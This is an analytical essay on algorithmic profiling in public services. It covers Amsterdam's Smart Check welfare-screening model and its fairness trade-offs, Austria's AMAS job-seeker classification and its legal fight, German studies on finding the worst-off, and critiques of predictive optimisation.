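When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced, which may delay the payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy.

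Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It also projected savings of €2.4 million a year, so saving money was one of the aims, as it was at DWP.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its features so that staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee there checked whether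 the flag made sense, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

The target variable was whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and treated its own staff's conclusion in each case as the right answer. It admitted that this labelling was open to interpretation. The label also covered more than fraud, because the city was looking for applications with major errors, which honest people also make. More than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers in their ordinary work flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

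### Four ways to count the mistakes

Lighthouse Reports published four statistics for the city's first version of the model.

| Statistic | Definition | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Everyone flagged ÷ whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
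| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch applicants who had given no cause for investigation, compared with 26% of their Dutch counterparts, but its flags on non-Dutch applicants were right more often. A critic of the model could cite the first comparison, and a defender could cite the second.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. An investigation without due cause harms the person investigated, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

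The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) shows how a team could arrive at this choice. It reproduces a University of Chicago decision tree in which the team decides whether it cares about who gets selected or who suffers errors, whether it trusts its labels, and whether the intervention helps or punishes people. If the intervention is punitive, the team finally chooses whether to equalise risk for everyone in the group, only the people flagged, or only the people who did nothing wrong. Choosing everyone leads to the false positive share.

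The handbook also mentions the practical advantage that a team can calculate this statistic without knowing whom the model missed. That mattered in Amsterdam because staff in the first trial reinvestigated only the applications the model had flagged.

The disadvantage is that the false positive share is a poor measure of the risk to a blameless individual. Dividing it by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group that did not need investigating, and subtracting that from 1 gives the base rate. The base rate is 1 − 13.70/25.86, or about 47%, for Dutch applicants and 1 − 17.68/43.88, or about 60%, for non-Dutch applicants. These rates resemble the training data and do not estimate the share of ordinary applicants who make serious errors. If the city had brought the false positive share to exactly 15% in both groups, an applicant with nothing wrong would have had a 28% chance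 of being flagged if Dutch and a 37% chance if non-Dutch. The group with the higher base rate has proportionally fewer blameless members, so the same share of wrongful flags gives each of them a higher risk.

Which error matters most depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false positive rates suit decisions to detain people, while a screening test that only leads to further review may need equal rates of missed cases. Smart Check was a screening test, but the further review could include a home visit.

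### Why the statistics conflict

Explaining why no model could have satisfied everyone requires two more quantities. Precision is the share of flags that are right, or 1 minus the false discovery rate. Recall is the share of investigation-worthy applicants whom the model flags. The published figures imply the following results per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
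|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Missed | 261 | 243 |
| Rightly left alone | 393 | 226 |
| Precision | 60% | 67% |
| Recall | 44% | 59% |

Let p be a group's base rate. The model rightly flags a share p × recall of the group. For every right flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones, so it wrongly flags a share p × recall × (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing by 1 − p, the proportion who did not need investigating, gives

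false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall.

For Dutch applicants this is 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259, and for non-Dutch applicants it is 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439. Both match the published rates.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this identity to settle an argument about COMPAS, an American score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When base rates differ this much, a score that is equally reliable for both groups must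 have unequal error rates.

The identity implies a narrow theorem. If two groups have different base rates, and a model gets some of its flags right and some wrong in each group, then its precision, recall and false positive rate cannot all be equal across the groups. When precision and recall are equal, the last two factors in the identity are the same for both groups but the first differs, so the false positive rates must differ. For example, with a precision of 64% and a recall of 50% in both groups, Smart Check would have had a false positive rate of 25% for Dutch applicants and 42% for non-Dutch applicants.

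The theorem has a slightly wider exception than the one people usually state, which is perfect prediction. A model that never flags anyone wrongly has a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, and it can still miss cases, as long as it misses the same share in each group.

Any two of the three quantities can be equal across groups. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that precision and recall can both be equal when base rates differ, as long as the agency accepts different false positive rates. The conflict can arise even when everyone treats the groups the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a calibrated score, where a given score implies the same risk in every group. With base rates of 50% and 30% and one threshold for everybody, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%.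 *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, uses this tension to argue against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

The city's own statistic, the false positive share, is not one of the three in the theorem. In principle, a model could flag 40% of each group with a false discovery rate of 36%, which would give both groups a false positive share of 14.4%. Despite the groups' different base rates, only one of the four published statistics, the false positive rate, would then differ between them, at 27% and 36%.

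The theorem shows that when base rates differ, the gaps between groups cannot all be closed completely, but they can all narrow together. If a better model had made half as many wrongful flags and half as many misses in both groups, the differences between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would have shrunk on all four statistics. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the theorem when it describes the trade-off as mathematically guaranteed, so that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

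The city could have avoided the trade-off that Lighthouse describes even without a better model. If it had cancelled a random quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, the gap in false positive rates would have fallen from 18 percentage points to 7, the gap in the share flagged from 18 to 5, and the gap in the false positive share from 4 to less than 1. The false discovery rates would not have changed, and recall would have been 44% for both groups. This would be a poor policy because it openly uses nationality and would miss another 88 applications worth investigating per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. Whether the narrower gaps justify that loss is a question of values, which the theorem does not settle.

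### Reweighting the data

The city tested its first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

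The team then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies seldom do. The caseworkers' errors were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. The model was therefore introducing a bias against migrants that the existing process did not have.

To remove it, the team reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants whom staff had found worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whom staff had cleared, and less weight to everyone else. The standard version of this method makes the label statistically independent of the group. Suppose 200 of 500 Western applicants and 300 of 500 non-Western applicants have the label. The method counts each labelled Western applicant and each unlabelled non-Western applicant as 1.25 people, and everyone else as about 0.83, so that half of each group has the label in the weighted data. Nationality is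 not an input to the model, but features correlated with it are now less useful for predicting the label.

In effect, reweighting trains the model as if the groups had the same base rate. This correction is sensible if the recorded difference came from caseworkers who were harsher on migrants. If migrants really made more errors, perhaps because their paperwork was more complicated, the model would learn something untrue about them. The training data can't show which explanation is right, because the same caseworkers produced the labels.

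Reweighting worked on the city's chosen measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. The first model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and that gap grew too. The city had corrected only for nationality, and told the journalists that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

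### The live pilot

From June to August 2023 (the city dates the pilot from April), Smart Check screened all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total, and its flags now had real consequences. This time, Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were correct about as often as theirs.

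The City of Amsterdam gives a more favorable account on its project page, saying that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The page gives no figures, whereas Lighthouse Reports used counts of correct and incorrect flags that the city had supplied for each group. Both comparisons are imperfect because, according to Lighthouse, the model completely replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the caseworkers' results have to come from an earlier period.

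In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm that had shown "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

The theorem explains only why the city could not have equalised precision, recall and the false positive rate by finding better weights, as long as the base rates differed. It does not explain why there were more investigations or why the bias changed direction.

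The threshold probably caused the extra investigations. The city had developed the model on data in which more than half of the cases needed investigating, then applied it to ordinary applicants, among whom such cases are much rarer. Suppose the model catches 44% of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flags 26% of those that do not, as the first version did with Dutch applicants. When 47% of applications need investigating, 60% of its flags are right. If only 7% did, it would still flag 27% of all applicants, and just 11% of those flags would be right. The pilot's results were not that bad, but Lighthouse also concluded that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have easily fixed this problem.

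The reversal is harder to explain, and Lighthouse calls the deterioration difficult to attribute. The team had chosen its weights to cancel out a difference between nationalities in one set of past cases. If that difference was smaller among new applicants, or if nationality correlated with different features, the same weights would have overcorrected. The low threshold may also have contributed, because the size and even the direction of the gap between two groups can depend on the threshold.

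Chance could also explain the difference, at least between men and women. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the gap would be only 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. With more wrongful flags, the same relative difference would be stronger evidence of a real disparity. A pilot of this size could not rule out discrimination, which the city had promised to do. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing.

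### What equal shares left undecided

The constraint required the same share of wrongful flags in both groups but did not limit that share. Amsterdam could have met it either by cutting the false positive share of non-Dutch applicants from 17.7% to 13.7% or by wrongly flagging another 40 out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. This is Rosenfeld and Xu's objection to fairness constraints, and it is why the city still needed its other aims.

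The bias analysis also took the label for granted, although every statistic in it depends on which flags staff judged to be right or wrong. The first model's flags looked more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, with a false discovery rate of 33% compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. If staff had been wrong about one in ten of the flags they upheld for non-Dutch applicants, the true rate would have been 40% for both groups. The fairness handbook tells teams to ask whether they trust their labels, but adds that for most datasets they generally can. That was too optimistic here, because the city itself considered this label subjective.

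Somebody also has to choose which groups to compare. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned in a letter that reweighting by migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, women with a migration background. A team that corrected for them might then find a problem among migrant women in certain postcodes. Groups can always be divided further, but each division leaves less data per group. Six yes-or-no characteristics make 64 combinations, which would leave an average of 25 pilot applications in each. The city's decision to correct for nationality was understandable after the childcare scandal, but there was no mathematical reason to prioritize nationality over parenthood.

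The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021 and called for the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's personal data in this way was disproportionate. It also objected to treating age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and cut the number of variables, but continued with the project. One member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled that everyone on the council had been against it.

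De Zwart reached a similar conclusion and, in early November 2023, advised the city to end the project, because it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. He also questioned whether a government may ever judge citizens by data on other people's past behaviour. Equalising the false positive share between groups, such as men and women, does not address these objections.

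More procedural protection may not change many minds either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study of what benefit recipients think about AI in welfare decisions. In that study, a hypothetical right of appeal increased recipients' trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of AI in these decisions.

The officials' best reply was that working without Smart Check was also unfair. Until 2007 the department had visited every applicant at home, and Bodaar said Smart Check was meant to limit checks to the people who really needed them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that cancelling it meant going back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. De Koning thought the Participation Council would never have supported the project, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit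 system.

Berkers's point is strong against anyone who regards the old process as neutral, but the council did not regard it that way. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination by caseworkers, she said her group had always complained of it. The critics wanted the city to deal with other problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the burden on claimants of documenting every change in their circumstances. De Koning's remark about emotion does not address the council's argument about proportionality, which rested on a figure of 3% and a judgment about privacy.

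Elected city council members had little chance to weigh these arguments beforehand, because they learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was being informed rather than asked. She thought the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified, and wondered whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents.

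De Zwart asked why the city did not use the same techniques to find people who are entitled to social assistance but have never applied for it. Under the fairness handbook's decision tree, this would count as an intervention that helps people, so the team would equalise the model's failures to find eligible people. Researchers have since gone further in homelessness services by defining fairness in terms of the benefit that people receive. Amsterdam has no such plans for Smart Check. Bodaar answered "Niente, zero, nada" when asked about using AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

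## Job seekers in Austria and Germany: one prediction, opposite priorities

Amsterdam used its model to pick out people to check, but public employment services more often use predictions to decide whom to help. When somebody registers as unemployed, a model estimates their chances of finding work, and the service uses the estimate to ration training, subsidised jobs and caseworkers' time. Most countries with such a system use it to identify the people most likely to stay unemployed and help them early. Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) planned instead to use a similar prediction to focus support on people with middling chances.

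### How AMAS sorted job seekers

AMS began planning a profiling system in 2015. Long-term unemployment had stayed high after the financial crisis, and AMS thought its programmes were achieving too little for their cost. It commissioned the research firm Synthesis Forschung to build the system, called AMAS (Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem, or labour market opportunities assistance system).

*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) sets out the two target variables in AMAS. The short-term target was at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term target was at least 180 days within two years. People with more than a 66% chance of meeting the short-term target went into the high group, people with less than a 25% chance of meeting the long-term target went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group. A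 few fixed rules overrode the predictions. For example, anyone with a job offer went into the high group, and nobody under 25 could be placed in the low group. Both targets count days worked, regardless of the job's pay or quality.

Synthesis published an example of its formula for the short-term target. The baseline is a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, no more than compulsory schooling, no health problems, a steady record of work in services and a home in a favourable region, who has a 52% chance of meeting the target. A completed apprenticeship would raise his chance to 59%, while being 50 or older would lower it to 35%. A woman with the same record as the baseline man has a 49% chance, or 45% if she has caring duties, which the formula counted only for women. The working system instead sorted past clients into small groups with the same characteristics and used the share of each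 group who had found enough work as the predicted chance.

### Why the middle group came first

AMS expected people in the high group to find work quickly anyway, so expensive programmes would make little difference to them. It believed people in the low group were too far from the labour market to benefit enough. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting plan. The middle group would get most of the training, wage subsidies and subsidised jobs, along with more intensive counselling. The low group would mainly get a cheaper counselling service run by outside organisations. AMS said this would give its own staff more time for the middle group. Caseworkers kept the final say.

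Whether this order is efficient depends on how much training raises each group's chance of being in work, which AMAS did not estimate. Suppose that a training place costs the same for everyone and raises that chance from 15% to 18% in the low group, from 45% to 55% in the middle group and from 80% to 82% in the high group. A hundred places would then put 3 more people into work if they went to the low group, 10 if they went to the middle group and 2 if they went to the high group, so AMS's plan would be right. If training instead raised the low group's chance from 15% to 30%, a hundred places would put 15 more of them into work, and the low group should come first. Everyone's chances without training are the same in both cases, so even a perfect prediction of those chances couldn't show which group should come first.

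A moral principle can also reverse the order. Under leximin, the low group comes first however small its gain. With the first set of numbers, a planner using welfare weights would also put the low group first if a job for a low-group member counted more than 3.3 times as much as a job for a middle-group member.

Like the child-welfare models, AMAS did not strictly measure need, because it learned from years in which AMS was already supporting people. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) points out that its score is therefore a person's chance of employment if caseworkers continue to allocate support as before.

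### What the programmes achieved

Eppel and colleagues, economists at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, tested AMS's belief with records of people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before AMAS could influence who got help. They had no access to AMS's scores, so they rebuilt the model and adjusted its cut-offs to get groups similar in size to AMS's. This put 28% of job seekers in the low group, 59% in the middle and 13% in the high group. They matched each person who entered a programme with up to four similar people who had not, and compared the shares of participants and non-participants who were in unsubsidised work three years later.

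| Programme | Middle group, without and with help | Gain in points | Low group, without and with help | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training by outside providers | 46.0%, 50.5% | 4.5 | 21.5%, 23.8% | 2.3 |
| Course subsidies | 48.3%, 53.9% | 5.7 | 21.1%, 27.6% | 6.5 |
| Temporary public or non-profit jobs | 38.7%, 43.1% | 4.4 | 18.4%, 24.0% | 5.6 |
| Wage subsidies, upper estimate | 47.8%, 66.1% | 18.3 | 25.1%, 49.0% | 23.9 |
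| Wage subsidies, lower estimate | 65.2%, 66.1% | 1.0 | 49.0%, 49.0% | 0.0 |

The upper estimate for wage subsidies assumes that none of the subsidised jobs would have existed without the subsidy, and the lower estimate assumes that all of them would have. An earlier evaluation estimated that about half would have. On that assumption, the low group gained more from wage subsidies than the middle group did. The low group also gained more from temporary jobs and slightly more from course subsidies. Only training by outside providers clearly helped the middle group more.

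The figures for temporary jobs suggest how AMS could have gone wrong. Three years after entering one, 43% of people in the middle group were working, compared with 24% in the low group, so the scheme looks far more successful in the middle. Without the scheme the difference would have been slightly wider, at 20 points instead of 19, because the scheme actually helped the low group a little more. In an earlier report on the same research, Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*, suggest that AMS may have relied on raw success rates like these. (The Vienna Chamber of Labour and the Austrian Trade Union Federation, both of which represent workers, commissioned that report.)

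Allocating training places still requires a choice of values. If new participants gained as much as past ones, moving 1,000 training places from the low group to the middle group would put about 22 more people in work after three years. An agency should refuse the move if it values a job for someone in the low group about twice as much as a job for someone in the middle group. Eppel and colleagues also express the gains as a percentage of the employment rate without training, and by that measure the low group gains slightly more, 10.8% against 9.9%. Choosing this measure is close to choosing a sum of logarithms as the welfare function.

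The comparison is limited because caseworkers may have picked more motivated people for the programmes in ways the records don't show. The study also did not compare the cost of a place in each group or test the outside counselling that the low group would have received instead. But AMS had proposed the change on grounds of efficiency, and these estimates gave little reason to expect a gain, except perhaps in training.

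### Women marked down, women marked up

When AMS released the formula in 2018, researchers, journalists and privacy groups objected that it lowered women's scores. Some argued that it would carry past discrimination in the labour market into decisions about support. The audit by Achterhold and colleagues, the first to test the model on real job seekers with fairness statistics, found instead that AMAS put too many women in the high group, which had the lowest priority for help.

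The audit used data on 678 people under 25 who registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014. The researchers rebuilt the version of AMAS for young adults from its published coefficients and set aside 30% of the sample for testing. The model misclassified 33% of the test group. About two-thirds of these young people did not find enough work to meet the short-term target, so a rule that put everyone in the middle group would have been right about as often. Half of those AMAS placed in the high group did not meet the target, although AMS's documentation had reported that 73% of such predictions were right.

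In this audit, a false positive is someone the model predicts will find work but who does not. Because the high group gets little support, each false positive is also an exclusion error. AMAS made this mistake with 7% of the people who failed to find enough work. The rate was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men, which implies that nearly all the people wrongly excluded were women. Women in the sample found work more often than men, by 9 percentage points, but the model exaggerated the difference. However, the test group was small, with about 200 people, and AMAS put only about 20 of them in the high group.

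The critics and the auditors were looking at different versions of the model. The main formula subtracts 0.14 from a woman's score before converting it to a probability, while the version for young adults adds 0.20. Both versions subtract more for women with caring duties. A lower score can increase or reduce a woman's support, depending on which cut-off she is near. If the man with the 52% chance had one short spell of unemployment in the previous four years, his chance would rise to 68%, which would put him in the high group. A woman with the same record would have a 65% chance, so she would go into the middle group and could get the expensive programmes. The critics were still right to worry about the deduction, because further down the scale a similar one could move a woman from the middle group to the low group, where she would lose access to those programmes. Young adults couldn't enter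 the low group, so a higher score could only reduce their support.

Achterhold and colleagues then tried several corrections. One adjusted AMAS's predictions separately for women and men. It cut the gap in false positive rates from 19 points to 4 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 64%, but it raised the overall false positive rate from 7% to 11%. The published figures imply that the rate fell from about 19% to 14% for women and rose from almost zero to about 10% for men, so much of the gap closed because the corrected model wrongly excluded more men.

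Adding a fairness constraint during training worked better. The researchers first trained a new model on their own data without the constraint, and its false positive rate was 23 points higher for women than for men. Training with the constraint removed the gap and lowered accuracy from 69% to 66%. The overall false positive rate stayed at 13%, still nearly twice AMAS's original rate. All these corrections rest on the assumption that people with good prospects should get less help.

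### Five years in court

AMS planned to introduce AMAS nationwide at the start of 2021. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited it, arguing that AMS had no legal basis for profiling people in this way. The Federal Administrative Court sided with AMS that December, but the authority appealed, and the Supreme Administrative Court ordered a new examination. The case then depended on whether the computed score would largely determine caseworkers' decisions. If so, Austria would need a specific law to permit the system.

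On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports the court's finding that AMAS did not amount to a prohibited automated decision, because advisers could use other information and override the system. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use. But the ban had also covered stored data, and AMS had deleted everything in the autumn of 2020, losing most of an investment of about €2.5 million. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project and would probably use AI today instead of the old regressions.

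The courts had to decide who was making the decisions, not whether the middle group should come first. A system that helped the wrong people could therefore have passed the same test.

### Finding the worst-off in Germany

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) describes a planner with the opposite priority, who wants to find the people who are worst off, such as those who will be out of work longest, and offer them support. The paper uses German records to simulate such a system. Given Austria's groups, this planner would start with the low group and might never reach the middle one.

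Their objective has three ingredients. The planner wants to reach the worst-off share β of the population and can screen a share α. The quality of the predictions is R², the proportion of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, which runs from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one. The value of the system, V, is the share of the worst-off whom it finds. If outcomes and prediction errors follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and the errors are unrelated to the predictions, then

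V(α, β, R²) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β, with ρ = √R².

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a cut-off on the standard normal curve. Φ₂ is the probability that the predicted and actual outcomes, modelled as standard normal variables with correlation ρ, both fall below their cut-offs.

Suppose an agency wants to reach the worst-off 20%, can screen 20%, and has a model with an R² of 0.25. Both cut-offs are Φ⁻¹(0.2), or about −0.84, and ρ is 0.5. Φ₂ is then about 0.087, so 8.7% of the population are both worst-off and screened. Dividing by 0.2 gives V ≈ 0.44. Among 1,000 people, the agency would find about 87 of the 200 worst-off, compared with 40 if it chose at random.

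The agency could now double its capacity or improve its model by the same number of points.

| System | α | R² | Share of the worst-off found | Number found, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.25 | 44% | 87 |
| Better prediction | 0.2 | 0.45 | 54% | 109 |
| More capacity | 0.4 | 0.25 | 69% | 138 |

The prediction-access ratio is the gain from extra capacity divided by the gain from better prediction. Here it is (0.690 − 0.436) / (0.544 − 0.436), or about 2.4, so the agency should choose capacity if 200 more places cost less than 2.4 times as much as the better model. A ratio above 1 doesn't by itself favour capacity, because a point of R² and a point of capacity can have very different prices.

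Extra screening capacity usually helps more than better prediction. For small improvements of equal size, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that the ratio of the gain from capacity to the gain from prediction is at least 1 whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the share of people the agency wants to reach (β) is between 3% and 50%, and the agency can't screen more people than it wants to reach. The ratio becomes very large when places are very scarce. An agency that can screen 1% of people and wants to reach 20% will find at most a twentieth of its target group even with perfect predictions, so better prediction can't achieve much.

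Improving predictions helps more than adding places in two extreme cases. If the model explains almost nothing, the agency is choosing nearly at random, so even a little information helps a lot. If the model is almost perfect and there are exactly as many places as people to reach, extra places add little, but better predictions can still correct the remaining mistakes.

The German records do not fit the assumed bell curves, but they gave similar results. They cover 274,515 job seekers and 553,980 unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015. The researchers trained a model on the earlier years to predict how long people would be out of work, then tested it on those who became unemployed in 2015. Its R² was only 0.15, which is normal for predictions of this kind.

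About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. An agency that screened the 10% of job seekers with the longest predicted spells would find 28% of the long-term unemployed. It would find 56% by screening 25% of job seekers, and three-quarters by screening about 40%. Increasing screening capacity by 10 percentage points generally helped find more of the long-term unemployed than raising R² by 0.1, unless the agency was already screening a large share of job seekers.

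The researchers also tried a decision tree with four levels of questions, simple enough to print on one sheet of paper. It found between 1% and 8% fewer of the worst-off than the complex model. An agency could make up the difference by screening a few more people, and its caseworkers could explain every decision.

V involves several value judgements. Like the poverty-line objective, it gives equal credit for finding anyone past the cut-off, whether they will be out of work for 13 months or two years. It also treats screening the wrong person as harmless, which is reasonable for an offer of advice but would not be for DWP's benefit checks. Above all, V measures whom the agency finds, not whether support then helps them. The paper considers only settings where effective help already exists. The Austrian estimates offer some support for that assumption, since all four programmes raised employment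 in the low group on average, though wage subsidies may have barely done so.

### The welfare surface

An agency can use V to decide what to do with more places or better predictions, but it also has to decide what data to collect and how much help each person gets. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues treat all of these as choices in their 2026 paper, the source of the Ethiopian simulation. For each combination of capacity, data and benefit size, they work out the best rule for choosing recipients and the welfare it would produce. They call the plot of welfare across all combinations the welfare surface, and its higher points represent better programmes.

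The slope of the surface along each ingredient shows how much good a small increase in that ingredient does. The prediction-access ratio is the ratio of two such slopes. If an agency has divided its budget well between two ingredients, that ratio equals the ratio of their costs. For example, suppose one more point of capacity does four times as much good as one more point of data coverage but costs eight times as much. The agency should then move money from capacity to data until the two ratios match.

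The German study compared adding capacity with collecting more information about each job seeker. It used a 2% sample of German labour market records and divided the information into five groups, ranging from basic demographic facts to employment histories. Most of the improvement came from one group, the person's past dealings with the employment agency, and the others added little. If each group cost as much as five points of capacity (an illustrative assumption), the agency should buy the most useful information first and then spend on capacity. A simple rule based on past unemployment might be enough.

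In the Ethiopian case, the planner also chooses the size of the benefit, which the earlier simulations fixed at $100. With the CRRA function and surveys covering 20% of households, a typical programme that pays 5% of households would do better to make larger payments to fewer households. As the budget grows, the best plan switches abruptly from large payments for a few households to smaller payments for many. This jump disappears if the planner can also change the number of surveys, so the advice depends on which choices the planner leaves open.

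These results come from formulas applied to survey data, and nobody measured what a larger transfer did for an Ethiopian household. The German surface has a narrower purpose, because its height measures only the number of long-term unemployed people the agency reaches. To draw a surface for its own plan, AMS would first have had to decide whether the height should measure people reached, jobs gained or a weighted combination of the two.

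### The case against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) goes beyond calling for a better objective and argues that it is usually illegitimate to base decisions about people on predictions of their future. It defines predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. AMAS fits this description, although its statistics were simple. South Africa's bank check does not, because it applies a fixed rule. Smart Check does not either, because it learned to imitate caseworkers' past conclusions.

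Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS. They raise seven objections and find at least partial evidence for each in all eight cases. Some objections, such as targets that don't match what the agency cares about and error rates that differ between groups, have already come up in other cases. Others concern models applied to unfamiliar populations, outcomes that nobody can predict well, and people who change their behaviour to get a better score. They also argue that a proper appeals system would use up much of the staff time that automation is supposed to save.

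Their main objection is that one cannot tell from a prediction of someone's outcome whether help would change it. A school's model might correctly give two pupils the same high risk of dropping out, one because her family is moving to another city and the other because he is failing his courses. Tutoring could keep the second pupil in school but would do little for the first. A decision based on the prediction can also change the outcome, as when a judge sets higher bail because of a high risk score and thereby makes the defendant more likely to reoffend.

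A focus on prediction can also narrow the options an agency considers. Predicting who will miss a court date leads naturally to detaining those people, while a court that sets out to reduce missed dates might look for ways to help people attend.

Evidence from employment services supports the main objection. Eppel and colleagues describe a study of a Kentucky programme that required benefit claimants with long predicted spells of unemployment to attend employment services. The programme worked on average, but the researchers found little systematic relationship between a claimant's score, which predicted how long they would stay on benefits, and how much the services helped them.

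One reply is that agencies without a model still have to choose, and may choose badly, whether they rely on rules or on caseworkers' judgement. Johnson and Zhang point out that official rules often have vague goals and crude categories, and that interest groups can lobby to have their members included. Eppel and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which caseworkers' choices of programme led to about the same employment rates as random assignment would have. Wang and colleagues answer Johnson and Zhang that governments can test their rules, and that well-designed formulas simple enough to work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. The German decision tree supports the point about accuracy.

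Another reply, from Kleinberg and colleagues, is that some decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has to know whether it will rain, and taking the umbrella won't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues say they have never come across a real policy problem like this. That may be too strong, because whether a problem has this form depends partly on the objective. If an agency gets full credit for reaching someone who will be unemployed for over a year and none for reaching anyone else, it needs only the probability of long-term unemployment to rank people. An agency can defend that objective if it believes it owes support to the people in greatest need, or if it has evidence that the support helps all of them about equally. AMS could not use this defence, because it justified its priorities by the results it expected.

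An agency that cares about results could predict gain directly, as researchers have done for cash transfers. The Swiss study found that rules based on predicted gains performed significantly better than caseworkers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge such methods but warn that they need extra assumptions or data, and that an agency may have to wait years to see the outcomes. These are serious drawbacks, and they undermine the promise that an agency can train a model on the records it has and start ranking people.

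Wang and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof should lie with the developers and agencies that want to use such a system. Before the planned launch in 2021, AMS could have met part of that burden by comparing how its programmes affected the low and middle groups. The economists made this comparison in 2022, using administrative records that went no further than 2019.

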